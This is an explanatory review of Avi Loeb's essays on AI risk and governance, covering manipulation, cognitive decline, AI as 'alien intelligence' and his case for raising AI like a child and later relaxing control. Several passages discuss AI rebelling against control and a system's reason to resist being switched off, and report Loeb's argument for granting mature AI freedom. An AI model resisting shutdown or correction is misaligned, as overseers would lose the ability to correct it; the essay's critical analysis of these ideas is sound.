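# Avi Loeb on the risks of AI and how society should govern it

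## Who Avi Loeb is and how he came to write about AI

Abraham (Avi) Loeb is an astrophysicist at Harvard University. His research covers black holes, the first galaxies and, for about the last ten years, the search for traces of alien technology that may have reached the solar system. He is not a researcher in artificial intelligence (AI), but since 2021 he has written dozens of short essays about it. In them he warns of AI's dangers, compares training an AI system to raising a child, and asks for laws that would reward and punish AI systems.

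Loeb has strong, conventional credentials in astronomy. He chaired Harvard's astronomy department from 2011 to 2020 and has written hundreds of papers. The biographical note in his *Our Future May Be Better with AI-Scientists* (2021) lists him as founding director of Harvard's Black Hole Initiative and head of the Institute for Theory and Computation, part of the astrophysics center that Harvard shares with the Smithsonian. He also chaired the advisory board of Breakthrough Starshot, a privately funded plan to send tiny probes to a nearby star. Earlier, he served on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and chaired the National Academies' Board on Physics and Astronomy, so he knew something about how governments take scientific advice before he began advising on AI.

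Loeb gained public fame through ʻOumuamua, which in 2017 became the first interstellar object that astronomers had seen passing through the solar system. It was getting a slight extra push away from the Sun. Comets get such a push when their ice turns to gas, but nobody saw a comet's tail. Other astronomers proposed an unusual comet or a chunk of exotic ice, while Loeb proposed that it could be a "light sail", a sheet thin enough for sunlight to push, which had come loose from an alien spacecraft. In 2021 he launched the Galileo Project, which collects data on objects near Earth that might be extraterrestrial equipment.

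Loeb later made more claims of this kind. In the summer of 2023 he led an expedition to the Pacific to dredge up remains of a meteor he considers interstellar. *Opinion Essays by Avi Loeb*, a dated list on his Harvard web page, includes dozens of numbered diary entries from that summer. In August he published "The IM1 Spherules from the Pacific Ocean Have Extrasolar Composition", about tiny beads from the sea floor (IM1 is his name for the meteor). Within weeks of the discovery of another interstellar object, 3I/ATLAS, in July 2025, he asked in the title of an essay whether it was alien technology.

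Many of his colleagues object. The Associated Press article *Harvard professor with polarizing alien theories is picked* (2026) reports that other astronomers accuse him of making exotic claims on little evidence, and that some dislike his habit of skipping peer review and going straight to the public. Steve Desch, an astrophysicist at Arizona State University who has challenged several of his theories, says that Loeb reaches wild conclusions by flawed methods while shunning the more established search for life beyond Earth. Loeb replies that his critics lack the imagination to consider new ideas. The dispute doesn't show whether his views on AI are right, but it is relevant because he works the same way on his AI essays, writing them quickly, for the general public, and mostly without a reviewer.

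In 2026 the White House picked Loeb to lead a new scientific advisory council on unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the current official term for UFOs (David, 2026, *White House appoints Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb*). According to Kovac (2026), in *The White House goes all in on aliens*, the council has no budget beyond some travel expenses and no access to classified UAP material, and Loeb had not met the president. The council reports to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and to a board of officials from the Pentagon, the FBI and other agencies, whose membership is secret. Loeb chose the council's members himself. They include Timothy Gallaudet, a retired rear admiral who claims that the United States has recovered crashed craft of nonhuman origin, and Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, who expects none of the exotic explanations to prove true. Loeb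 told the Associated Press that he starts by assuming that humans made the objects. The post gives him no say over AI policy.

### The essays

From 2018 to the middle of 2021, most of Loeb's popular pieces ran in *Scientific American*, a few each month. In August 2021 he began posting on Medium, a website where anyone can publish without an editor, while still placing some essays with *The Hill* and *The Debrief*. From early 2022 Medium was almost his only outlet, and after June 2, 2023 he stopped noting a venue on the list of his pieces.

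Loeb published more often as fewer editors were involved. He listed 18 essays in March 2023, 20 in June 2024 and 33 in April 2026. AI is a side interest in these essays. Only three of the 33 from April 2026 have AI or language models in the title. Between September 17, 2021 and April 30, 2026, 48 titles on his list plainly mention AI, GPT, large language models or machine learning.

| Year | Titles naming AI | Examples |
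|---|---|---|
| 2021 (from September) | 5 | "Will Autonomous AI Systems Replace Astronauts?"; "Should We Trust Our Future AI Scientists?" |
| 2022 | 4 | "The Beginner's Mind of Machine Learning"; "Understanding Ourselves Thanks to Sentient AI Systems" |
| 2023 | 8 | "Will Future AI Systems be Legally Liable?"; "AI Alignment Resembles Helicopter Parenting" |
| 2024 | 12 | "Viewing AI as Alien Intelligence"; "Could Academia Catch Up with AI?" |
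| 2025 | 10 | "The National Security Risk from a Dynamic ChatGPT"; "Generation AI" |
| 2026 (to April 30) | 9 | "Can AI Agents Solve the Publication Crisis in Academia?"; "Scientific-Integrity Theft by Artificial Intelligence" |

The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the count leaves out titles such as "Can Intelligence be Digitized?" (January 2022), which are likely but not certain to be about AI, and because Loeb's list is incomplete.

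Judging by their titles, Loeb's writings on AI changed subject over time. In 2021 nearly all of them were about space, including AI astronauts, AI scientists and the machines that other civilizations might send. He turned to creativity in February 2023, then to law and alignment in March and April, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, at that time its most capable language model. His subjects were most varied in 2024, ranging from legal liability and education to digital avatars of the dead. He wrote about national security and trust in information at the start of 2025, and a large share of his 2026 titles concern universities and scientific publishing.

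He also stops writing about AI for long stretches. His eight titles on it from 2023 all fall between February 22 and May 2. The next came in January 2024, after the Pacific expedition and months of essays about its results. In 2025 there is nothing on AI between April 15 and December 8, and for much of that time he wrote about little besides 3I/ATLAS, which appears in 32 of his 35 titles from November. Loeb writes about AI when it is in the news and drops it when something interesting appears in the sky. Essays written this way are unlikely to form a worked-out system, and where two of them disagree, he may have started afresh rather than changed his mind.

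### The argument for AI scientists

Loeb's essay of November 1, 2021 explains better than any title why an astronomer with his grievances would be drawn to AI. His list doesn't include it under its own title, but the closest entry, a *Debrief* piece of November 24 called "AI-Scientists May Usher In a Bright Future in the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence", may be the same text with a new headline.

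Most of the essay is about people. Loeb begins from the principle that evidence should guide policy, and complains that scientists refuse to treat anomalies as evidence that they have missed something. He argues that caution can't explain this, because physicists regularly take risks on speculative research. They spent 7.5 billion euros on the Large Hadron Collider in the hope of finding supersymmetry, a proposed family of partner particles, and hundreds of millions of dollars over four decades looking for one candidate for dark matter. They found neither. Looking for alien equipment seems to him no more speculative, since humans have launched five interstellar probes, a substantial fraction of Sun-like stars have an Earth-size planet at about the Earth's distance, and most stars formed billions of years before the Sun.

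Loeb argues that ego keeps astronomers from searching for civilizations smarter than ours. In his view, the search for microbes on Mars gets funding because finding them would threaten nobody's pride. Finding a smarter civilization would hurt astronomers' pride, so they demand extraordinary evidence before they will pay for the search that might produce it. Loeb calls this reasoning circular. He adds that the stigma around the search frightens young scientists who have careers to think about.

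Loeb brings up AI only near the end, as a solution. Machines that analyse data "autonomously, without guidance from humans" would lack these blinders. He suggests that an AI scientist would observe that `Oumuamua looks like no known comet or asteroid but does look like 2020 SO, an object that a telescope in Hawaii picked up in September 2020. 2020 SO showed the same kind of push from sunlight and also had no tail, and it turned out to be a rocket booster that NASA had launched in 1966. He adds that an AI scientist might also be the first to discover alien AI systems, since it would recognise them as technological relatives.

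This argument has some merit. A program that searches a telescope's catalogue has no tenure or reputation at stake, so it will flag an odd object even if doing so embarrasses someone. If the problem is that people ignore strange data, such software is a real remedy.

Loeb doesn't say what kind of machine he has in mind, which matters because a language model learns from human writing. On `Oumuamua, that means papers by the astronomers he accuses of prejudice, news coverage of the dispute, and his own many essays. Developers then usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, which pushes it toward what the raters find reasonable. Although such a model has no ego to protect, it can still reproduce the conclusions of people who did. Loeb's 2023 comparison of AI training to child-rearing only works if the machine comes to resemble its teachers.

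Suppose instead that the machine sees nothing but measurements. People still decide which instruments to build, which objects to compare and what counts as unusual. And flagging an anomaly is the easy part. To get from "this looks like 2020 SO" to "this is probably artificial", any reasoner, human or not, needs an estimate of how common artificial objects are in the first place. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the dependence explicit:

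odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence

Here the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the observation would be if the object were artificial than if it were natural. Suppose, for illustration, that a push without a tail is 100 times more likely from a thin manufactured shell than from a natural body. Someone who starts with odds of one to ten that an interstellar visitor is artificial ends up at ten to one in favour. Someone who starts at one to a million ends up at one to ten thousand, and keeps looking for a natural explanation such as unusual ice. The starting odds that 2020 SO was artificial were good because everyone knew that space agencies had left boosters drifting near the Earth's orbit, whereas nobody knows of any alien craft. Loeb's points about planets and old stars are an argument for better starting odds. It may be a decent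 one, but it is a human argument, and having a reader without an ego assess the evidence doesn't settle it.

The essay is weakest where Loeb decides in advance what an unprejudiced AI scientist would conclude. He has it agree with him about `Oumuamua, but gives readers no way to tell an unbiased AI from one that happens to share his opinion. His remark about kinship makes this worse, because an AI inclined to see relatives elsewhere in space would be biased too.

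### Alignment, the 2023 open letter and what Loeb signed

By 2023 Loeb was writing about the control of AI as well as its uses. One term in that debate is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its makers intend. Developers train modern systems on examples and feedback rather than writing their behaviour line by line. This makes alignment hard, because a system can do well in training while having learned something other than what its developers wanted.

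The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) brought such worries to a wide public. The institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. Developers and outside experts were to write shared safety rules during the pause. The request was narrower than its reputation, and the institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

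The letter was published on March 22, 2023. Loeb published five of his eight pieces on AI that year in the following six weeks, not counting one about tracking extraterrestrial objects. In April he opposed a moratorium. It would have been odd for him to have signed the letter a few weeks earlier, but whether he did is unconfirmed. It is also unconfirmed whether he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. That statement goes much further than the letter, calling for a prohibition on building AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

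Loeb signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. In a single sentence, the center wrote that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He is listed as "Abraham (Avi) Loeb" of Harvard, under "Other Notable Figures" rather than "AI Scientists". The center checked names by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, so the signature is unlikely to be a hoax.

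Loeb signed this statement a month after rejecting a moratorium. The two positions can be consistent, because the statement commits signatories to taking the risk seriously but not to any particular policy. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed it while running companies that were building the systems in question.

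## The dangers Loeb sees in AI

In May 2023, Loeb signed a statement in which the Center for AI Safety warned of extinction without explaining how AI might cause it. He has since been more specific, and most of the dangers he describes are much less severe than extinction. In essays and interviews from 2024 to 2026, he warned that AI will manipulate people into destructive acts, that people who rely on chatbots are losing the ability to think, and that AI is an alien intelligence that will surpass us. The pieces he lists from early 2025 include "The National Security Risk from a Dynamic ChatGPT" (January 14), "The Existential Risk from Polyamory of Artificial General Intelligence" (February 6) and "Superhuman AI is Closer Than We Think, for the Wrong Reason!" (March 30).

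### Manipulation

Loeb discussed his worries about AI on the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience*. The conversation probably dates from October 2025, because the title of an essay on his list for October 24 mentions the show. According to Calfkicker's *Joe Rogan Warns Against Overuse of AI and Social Media*, Loeb told Rogan that he expects AI systems to "drive people to do crazy stuff" and to manipulate the human mind "in ways that will make us the robots". His main worry is "not so much that they will bring calamity on their own".

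A disaster of this kind would require much less capable technology than a machine uprising. The AI system would need contact with a lot of people, which chatbots already have, and some skill at persuasion. It wouldn't need a body, access to weapons or superhuman intelligence. Engineers would also find the danger hard to contain, because cutting a system off from the internet doesn't control what it tells the person using it.

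Loeb doesn't make clear who would be behind the manipulation. A government or a fraudster could use AI to write propaganda. A company could train a chatbot to please its users, which might unintentionally lead it to encourage a disturbed user's delusions. Or an AI system with goals of its own could recruit people to carry them out. Loeb's wording, in which "they" manipulate us, fits this last case best. But that reading weakens his contrast with AI that brings calamity on its own, because a system that recruits people is still acting on its own, through them. The remedies also differ. Police can go after a fraudster, and a company can retrain its chatbot, but a system with its own goals is an alignment problem.

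His prediction is hard to test because it concerns what people do. Researchers can measure persuasion by randomly assigning some participants to talk with a chatbot, then comparing their opinions with those of the other participants. But changing an answer on a questionnaire is very different from committing a destructive act, and no ethics board would approve an experiment designed to provoke one.

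Rare effects are also hard to detect in experiments. If a billion people use chatbots and the conversations push one in a million of them to do something terrible, there would be a thousand disasters. An experiment with 10,000 participants would have only about a 1% chance of including one such person, so it could easily find nothing even if Loeb were right. Evidence for the worst cases therefore has to come from chat logs, court records and news reports. These can show that someone did something terrible after long conversations with a chatbot, but rarely whether that person would have done it anyway.

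So Loeb's ranking is plausible, but he hasn't given much reason to accept it. In the remarks Calfkicker quotes, he offers no example of an AI system driving anyone to do anything. He has some experience of AI deception. According to the title of his December 8, 2025 essay, YouTube had removed a fake, AI-generated channel of videos about 3I/ATLAS. Fake videos about 3I/ATLAS can mislead people about astronomy, which is a much milder harm than the one he described to Rogan.

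Rogan agreed with him and recommended moderation, saying that he treats AI like a glass of wine, which nobody should drink all day. Loeb said that he avoids social media, on advice his wife gave him about ten years ago. These habits may protect the people who keep them, but they do little about the kind of manipulation Loeb fears, because someone who never uses a chatbot can still be harmed by a neighbour who does.

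### Losing the ability to think

Moderation makes more sense as an answer to Loeb's other complaint in that interview, about students. Some had handed in work with references that an AI system had made up. "I'm really worried about that because the young people are not reading," he said, adding that they have little exposure to history and primary sources and so think less critically. Rogan disagreed slightly, as he thought easy access to AI was making people lazy rather than less intelligent.

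By early 2026 Loeb was making a stronger claim, and no longer only about the young. Wilkins, in *Harvard Professor Says AI Users Are Losing Cognitive Abilities*, quotes an essay in which Loeb says that some people around him "are starting to lose their cognitive abilities" through excessive use of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Wilkins doesn't name the essay. It may be "I'm Chat-GPTing, therefore I am!", which Loeb lists under March 1, 2026, but only the date connects them. Loeb compares the effect to the muscle loss of someone who takes public transport instead of walking. He adds that the only reliable way to test students now is to put them in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that would block their phones' signals.

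Wilkins objects that people who use public transport walk a great deal, and that drivers would have made a better comparison. Still, the muscle analogy makes Loeb's claim precise. Someone whose leg muscles have wasted will struggle to climb a hill even after getting off the bus. If AI has the same effect, heavy users should think worse even when they make an effort without the chatbot. They should do about as well as anyone else when they have to think for themselves if Rogan is right about laziness.

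Loeb's own evidence is what he has noticed among acquaintances, which isn't enough to separate the two. Wilkins supports him with a 2025 study by the Swiss researcher Michael Gerlich, which Wilkins says found that frequent use of AI tools can cause critical thinking to atrophy. But comparing people who use AI often with people who seldom use it can establish only a correlation, because the two groups may have differed from the start. People who dislike hard thinking, or aren't very good at it, have more reason to hand it to AI. Showing that AI use weakens critical thinking takes an experiment in which the researchers decide who uses AI.

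In an experiment of this kind, reported by Time, researchers at the MIT Media Lab divided 54 people from the Boston area, aged 18 to 39, into three groups and had them write several essays like those in the SAT, an American university entrance test. One group used ChatGPT, another used Google's search engine, and the third had no help. The researchers recorded activity across 32 regions of the brain with an EEG, which picks up electrical signals through the scalp. The ChatGPT users showed the lowest brain engagement. Over several months, they put less effort into each successive essay, and by the end they were often copying and pasting.

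This is better evidence than a comparison of habits, but most of it concerns people who were using ChatGPT at the time. It isn't surprising that somebody's brain does less while a machine writes the essay, and this doesn't show a lasting loss of ability. Only the fourth essay bears on Loeb's claim. People who had been using ChatGPT had to write it without the tool, and they did poorly.

Peter Attia MD, a health website, gives two reasons not to put much weight on this result. Only 18 people in total wrote a fourth essay, so the group that had given up ChatGPT was small. The fourth essay was also based on the previous three, and people who had let ChatGPT write those would naturally remember less of the material. The researchers would have had to set an entirely new assignment to find out whether repeated use had damaged people's abilities.

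The objection seems right, and it doesn't rule out Rogan's explanation. The experiment's results fit people who skipped the work and therefore didn't learn from it, but they don't show that these people had become worse at learning. Loeb's Faraday cage would come close to testing that, since students would do a new task without AI. A university could find out whether he is right by recording how much each student had used chatbots beforehand or, better still, by assigning that use at random.

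People have also long raised false alarms about new technologies. The Washington Post's *Is Artificial Intelligence rewiring our minds?* notes that Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful, that teachers in the 1970s worried about arithmetic when calculators became cheap, and that search engines later raised fears of "digital amnesia". Sam Gilbert, a cognitive neuroscientist at University College London, told the newspaper that some of these concerns are now about ChatGPT, and urged care in interpreting the MIT findings.

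Calculators are a less comforting precedent than they seem. People who use them probably are worse at long division, and society accepted that. But a calculator takes over one narrow skill, whereas a chatbot can read the sources, work out the argument and write it up, which is most of what a university course is meant to teach. Even if Loeb is wrong about lasting damage, students who never do these things won't learn them. The loss may also be uneven. Wilkins cites Pew Research Center findings that large numbers of teenagers use AI for their homework, with heavy use concentrated among minority and low-income students.

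### AI as an alien intelligence

Loeb calls AI "alien" first of all because of its hardware. He explains the comparison in *Will Contact With Non-Human Intelligence Involve Aliens or AI?*, an essay in The Debrief that he probably wrote in 2024, since he refers to astronomical searches starting in 2025 as still to come. Language models run on silicon rather than flesh and blood, and they consume gigawatts of power, compared with tens of watts for a brain. Their signals also move far faster. In the half-millisecond a chemical messenger needs to pass between two brain cells, light covers 150 kilometres, about a million times the width of a brain.

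Loeb concludes that we can do our best to align AI with humans through training and supervision, but that in the long run this may be like "putting lipstick on a pig". He also sees AI as a preview of what we might find if we discover alien technology, and suggests that "AI" could just as well stand for "alien intelligence".

The comparison of power is misleading because a brain serves one person, while a gigawatt powers a very large data centre that serves many people at once. A gigawatt could run 50 million brains at 20 watts each. If the data centre were serving several million people at the same moment, each conversation would use perhaps ten times a brain's power, and the difference would no longer look so alien.

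A more serious problem is that hardware doesn't determine how a system thinks. An abacus and a pocket calculator are built differently but give the same sums. Also, language models learn from human writing, which an intelligence from another planet would never have seen.

What AI systems produce is better evidence for Loeb's view. Curiosmos, a popular science website, reports that researchers at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology had AI design microchips. The circuits looked like nothing a human engineer would have drawn, but they were efficient and they worked. Loeb wasn't surprised, and regards such designs as a preview. A plausible explanation is that searching for a working circuit doesn't tie a program to engineers' habits, whereas learning to continue human text keeps a program close to ours. Developers now increasingly train language models by rewarding them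 for solving problems, by whatever route. If that makes models stranger, the cause will be their training, which developers can change, rather than the silicon.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari used the same phrase before Loeb's essays of 2024, with a different emphasis. *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) reported his speech at a London festival that September. Harari also pointed out that AI is "nonorganic", but he was frightened by its power. He called AI the first tool that can make decisions by itself, and predicted that it would absorb human culture and start producing a new one. He argued that people would be terrified if an alien species were due in five years that might cure cancer but would take control of the world from us, and said this one was "coming from California". He wanted to deny bots freedom of speech, forbid AI to pass as human, and tax large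 AI investments to pay for regulation. Harari uses aliens to make an audience feel a loss of control. Loeb is also attracted to the idea of aliens because he hopes to meet real ones, and in the same essay he writes of benefiting from their insights.

That may explain why he has become less impressed with AI. In the early 2026 essay that Wilkins quotes, Loeb uses the image of lipstick on a pig again, this time to argue that it is a mistake to regard AI "as similar to the beauty of the human mind". He is much more excited about finding "truly alien intelligence from another star". In the earlier essay he thought AI was too strange for us to make it human, but by 2026 he thought it was too crude to deserve the comparison. These two views can't easily both support a warning that AI will surpass us.

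### Counting parameters against synapses

Loeb bases his expectation that AI will surpass us mostly on comparing how many parameters a model has (the adjustable numbers set by training) with how many synapses the brain has (the junctions through which its cells pass signals). In The Debrief's *Will ET or AI Represent Our First Encounter with Superhuman Intelligence?*, which his list dates to May 25, 2024, he writes that once a language model has more connections than the brain has synapses, it should be "as unpredictable and fascinating as the human mind". He thought people had a good chance of meeting a superhuman intelligence, artificial or extraterrestrial, within the coming decade.

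He took the idea further two weeks later, after the investor Nicolas Berggruen asked him about consciousness over lunch. Science Times' *Harvard Professor Says We Might Encounter Superhuman Intelligence on Earth* (2024) summarises the resulting essay. Loeb holds that consciousness and free will emerge in any cognitive system that is complex enough. He believes that chatbots already have nearly as many connections as the brain, and that they will test his theory once they have more. He suggests that humans may need superhuman AI to understand extraterrestrials, a more ambitious version of the job he gave AI scientists in 2021.

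In 2023 Loeb credited GPT-4 with 100 trillion connections, within a factor of six of the brain's roughly 600 trillion synapses. OpenAI has never published the model's size, so nobody outside the company can check how close it comes to the brain. An unofficial estimate puts it at about 1.8 trillion parameters. The last column below shows how many times the model would have to double in size to match the brain.

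| Assumed size of GPT-4 | How many times larger the brain's count is | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 6 | 2.6 |
| 1.8 trillion | 333 | 8.4 |

As an illustration, if the largest models doubled in size every year, they would have caught up with the brain by the end of 2025 on Loeb's figure, and would do so in the second half of 2031 on the unofficial one. His forecast of a decade holds on either figure, but his claim that chatbots were already close to the brain does not hold on the smaller, unofficial one.

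There is no particular reason to expect anything to happen when an AI model's parameters outnumber the brain's synapses, because it isn't clear how the two compare. A parameter is a single number that stays fixed once training ends, while a synapse changes with use and responds to timing and chemistry, so one synapse may do the work of many parameters. But a computer can use the same parameter thousands of times while it writes a single answer.

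By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades and completing programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. This supports Loeb's forecast but weakens his explanation of it. If the models responsible still have fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, AI didn't need to pass that number to become superhuman in some fields. If they have more, his theory implies that they are conscious and have free will, which Curiosmos quotes him as expecting of such systems. But he doesn't explain how anyone would tell. A model that has learned from millions of human descriptions of inner life can produce another one whether or not it has an inner life.

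In his May 2024 essay, Loeb argues against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who had written that programs like ChatGPT have "ineradicable defects" and differ profoundly from the human mind. The mind, Chomsky wrote, works with small amounts of information and looks for explanations rather than correlations. Loeb answers the common complaint that language models make things up by joking that many of his summer interns do too. This doesn't address Chomsky's point about small amounts of information, since models need far more text than any child hears. But Loeb also writes that AI might make trivial mistakes on some tasks while showing superhuman intelligence on others, and that we could be slow to notice because we tend to play down the unfamiliar. This describes AI in 2026 much better than Chomsky's account does.

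### On the menu

Loeb ends the same essay by asking what happens to humans once they are no longer the smartest. He writes that we can take comfort in not being at the bottom of the food chain, but that we must make sure we are not on the "menu" of either extraterrestrials or AI.

Loeb doesn't explain why AI would prey on us. Predators hunt because they need food, and greater intelligence alone doesn't give a machine a motive to harm anyone. His other Debrief essay contains a more useful idea, though he applies it only to alien probes. He argues that they might use habitable planets as fuelling stations and take no more interest in us than strangers on a city street do. He also expects a shortage of electricity to halt AI's rapid growth within a decade or two. Together, these points suggest a danger much closer to the one that worries many alignment researchers, which is a capable system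 that isn't hostile to people but needs resources they are using. Such a system could be as harmful as a predatory one.

Loeb considers it essential "for us as a species to maintain superiority", as quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Is Actually a Form of ‘Alien Intelligence,’ Harvard Professor Claims*. This is puzzling because he expects AI to overtake us soon. Perhaps he means authority rather than intelligence, as ministers can stay in charge of advisers who are cleverer than they are. But that works only as long as the advisers accept the arrangement. Getting AI to accept it is a large part of alignment, which he compared to putting lipstick on a pig.

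## Loeb's case for raising AI like a child

A year before he compared alignment to lipstick on a pig, Loeb proposed getting AI systems to cooperate with people by treating them as good parents treat a growing child. He made the case in *Is AI Alignment Research Akin to “Helicopter Parenting”?*, published in The Debrief, which Loeb lists under a slightly different title and the date April 24, 2023. Helicopter parents manage their children's every decision, and Loeb thinks people risk doing the same to AI.

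The essay opens with a warning that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in 1960. If people start a machine too fast for them to correct, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. One natural conclusion is that people should never give up the ability to interfere. Loeb concludes that they should prepare to let go. His argument can be set out in six premises:

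1. Developers can teach an AI system values early on, as parents teach a child, though they can only hope that it will keep them.
2. An intelligent system appears to have free will once it is so complex that observers can't easily predict its actions.
3. Successors to GPT-4 will be that complex, judging by how close Loeb thinks the model already comes to the brain's number of connections.
4. People owe such systems the respect they give one another, and a lower status would be like denying freedom to their own children.
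5. Intelligent beings tend to rebel when others suppress their freedom, as human history shows.
6. Guidance, rewards and punishments work on people, and should work on machines made in their image.

Therefore, humans should guide AI systems while they are immature, and later persuade and reward them rather than dominate them.

Loeb makes a moral argument, that mature AI deserves freedom, and a practical one, that refusing it freedom would be dangerous. Either argument could be right even if the other is wrong. He thinks the danger is very large, and suggests that hostility between civilizations and their AI could be the "Great Filter", a hypothetical obstacle that destroys most civilizations and would explain why we haven't met any others.

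Despite his title, Loeb wants alignment research to supply the guidance, alongside rewards for systems that contribute and "retraining or mitigation of harmful outliers". He objects to control that never ends. But retraining fits badly with the rest of his proposal. The parents of a 30-year-old can argue with him or stop sending money, but they can't rewrite his values overnight, which is what a developer tries to do by retraining a model. People who keep this power over mature AI systems haven't let go, but giving it up would mean losing one of their best remedies for a dangerous system. Loeb doesn't say who would decide that a system is an outlier, or whether it could refuse retraining.

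### Free will and rebellion

Loeb's moral argument starts from free will, or the appearance of it, which he ties to what observers can predict. But being unpredictable isn't enough to earn respect, since nobody can predict where a roulette ball will land and we owe it none. A language model is in one way more predictable than the ball, because anyone with a copy can in principle get the same answer by running it on the same input with the same random numbers. People have a claim to respect mostly because they can suffer and have lives of their own. Loeb does refer to "sentient AI systems", but the only evidence of sentience he offers is the number of connections.

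Loeb's practical argument doesn't require AI to have free will or sentience, since a machine that only acted like a resentful prisoner would be dangerous enough. But his evidence comes from human history, and people who rebelled against slavery wanted freedom before anyone enslaved them. Breeding has turned wolves, which would not have tolerated a lead, into dogs, which mostly don't mind one. Whether an AI system would mind being controlled depends on the goals its training has given it.

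It might well mind. Models learn from human writing, which describes many revolts, some by robots, and the models may imitate these. A system with almost any goal also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. That reason would remain however respectfully people treated the system, so letting go would not obviously solve the problem.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) shares Loeb's worry that control may lead to resistance, and recommends "autonomy-supporting parenting". The comparison goes back to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 about training a machine like a child. More recently, Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, which studies the future, has compared narrow AI to a small child, human-level AI to a teenager and superintelligence to an adult, with parental control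 shrinking at each stage. The 2026 paper criticizes Glenn's version as too focused on control in the early years, and draws instead on Alfie Kohn, a writer on education who wants parents to rely on love, reason and respect. Kohn has spent much of his career arguing against rewards and punishments, so his advice conflicts with Loeb's "carrot and stick" approach.

The analogy works best for the AI that Loeb most wants to build. He writes that he is as proud of "our technological AI children" as of his two daughters, and hopes that AI astronauts will one day use 3D printers to replicate life on planets around other stars. Even the nearest star is more than four light years away, so a probe there would get no reply to a message until more than eight years after sending it. Its makers would have to let it act on its own, whether or not they believed in giving AI freedom, whereas a company can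 withdraw a chatbot the same day.

### What to teach it

Loeb was already using the comparison in an email to The Daily Galaxy, a science website, which Lifeboat Foundation reposted. He probably wrote it in 2021, since he mentions having recently started the Galileo Project. He suggests educating AI systems as we educate our kids, by giving them "our preferred set of values, goals and guiding principles" so that they can learn from experience. This leaves open whose values the systems would learn. Parents disagree about values too, but each family raises only its own children, while a few companies train the models that most people use.

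Loeb's last 2023 piece on AI, dated May 2, is titled "Training AI on Desired Content". Developers usually train a model on enormous quantities of text, good and bad, and address its behaviour only afterwards, as if a child read most of the internet before anyone taught it right from wrong. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) blame this order for models that are easily misaligned and lack deep-rooted values. They propose building alignment into a model's development from the start, which is much closer to what Loeb describes.

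Good content wouldn't be enough, because a system also learns from what its trainers reward. De Kai, in *Raising AI*, points out that if a person behaved as YouTube's recommendation system does, we would diagnose attention-seeking. The system didn't need bad examples to learn this behavior, because its developers trained it to capture people's attention, which sells advertising.

Some developers have moved closer to moral education since Loeb wrote. Prindle Institute's *Three Moral Puzzles in Claude’s Constitution* discusses an 84-page document in which Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent". By contrast, Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) describes alignment as "robust reasonable compliance", not love of humanity. People who plan to stay in charge of AI can make do with compliance, but it is worth little once people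 stop giving orders. Loeb needs more than compliance because anyone who plans to set AI free has to be confident of its character.

### What children are born with

Nature helps parents a great deal. A baby soon becomes attached to the people who look after it, wants their approval and is upset when others cry. Evolution gave parents the same instincts, so they have some idea of the mind they are teaching. Even people with terrible childhoods usually end up wanting recognisably human things. An AI system gets its goals from training, and those goals may differ from the ones its developers thought they were teaching.

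Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking how that could happen. "You don't get what you train for," he said. Evolution "trained" our ancestors to eat healthily, but it did so by giving them a liking for sweet and fatty food. While such food was scarce, that liking led them to eat healthily. Once people were capable enough to invent Oreos and Doritos, it no longer did. Soares expects the same of AI, where a small difference between what a system pursues and what its training rewarded can become a large one when the system gains new abilities.

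If Soares is right, Loeb's plan would relax control just when a hidden difference in goals starts to matter, because a system would earn its freedom by becoming more capable. Human parents take a similar risk, but a badly raised adult is about as powerful as other adults, who can restrain him. A superhuman AI system might have no equals able to restrain it.

The best reply is that developers have better ways to shape a model than evolution had to shape humans. Evolution couldn't adjust human appetites before Oreos reached the shops, but developers can put a model in strange situations, see what it does and train it again. They can also teach it directly about health, while evolution could only make sugar taste good. Many evolved feelings have also survived new technology. For example, most parents still love their children in a world with supermarkets and contraception.

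That seems enough to reject the idea that training is bound to fail. It helps Loeb's case less than it appears to, though, because it depends on developers continuing to test and correct the system, and they can't fully test how it will use powers it doesn't have yet. It supports supervising AI closely through a long childhood, but gives no reason to think anyone will know when that childhood should end.

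### Gopnik, Hanson and Hinton

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, also compares aligning AI to raising children. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, she recommends that people working on alignment look at parents, grandparents, babysitters and preschool teachers. In an interview that Belshaw quotes in *How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence*, she says humans have always had an alignment problem, because each generation has to pass on good goals to children who will live in different circumstances. According to *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026), she thinks a good caregiver supports the child's own developing agency and doesn't aim at a fixed result.

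This is a better argument for autonomy than Loeb's. Children will face situations their parents never imagined, so obeying old instructions would serve them badly whether or not they were inclined to rebel. Parenting is also far from alignment as developers usually understand it, because good parents accept that a child may choose goals they never intended. Parents can safely do so because most of what grown children choose is harmless.

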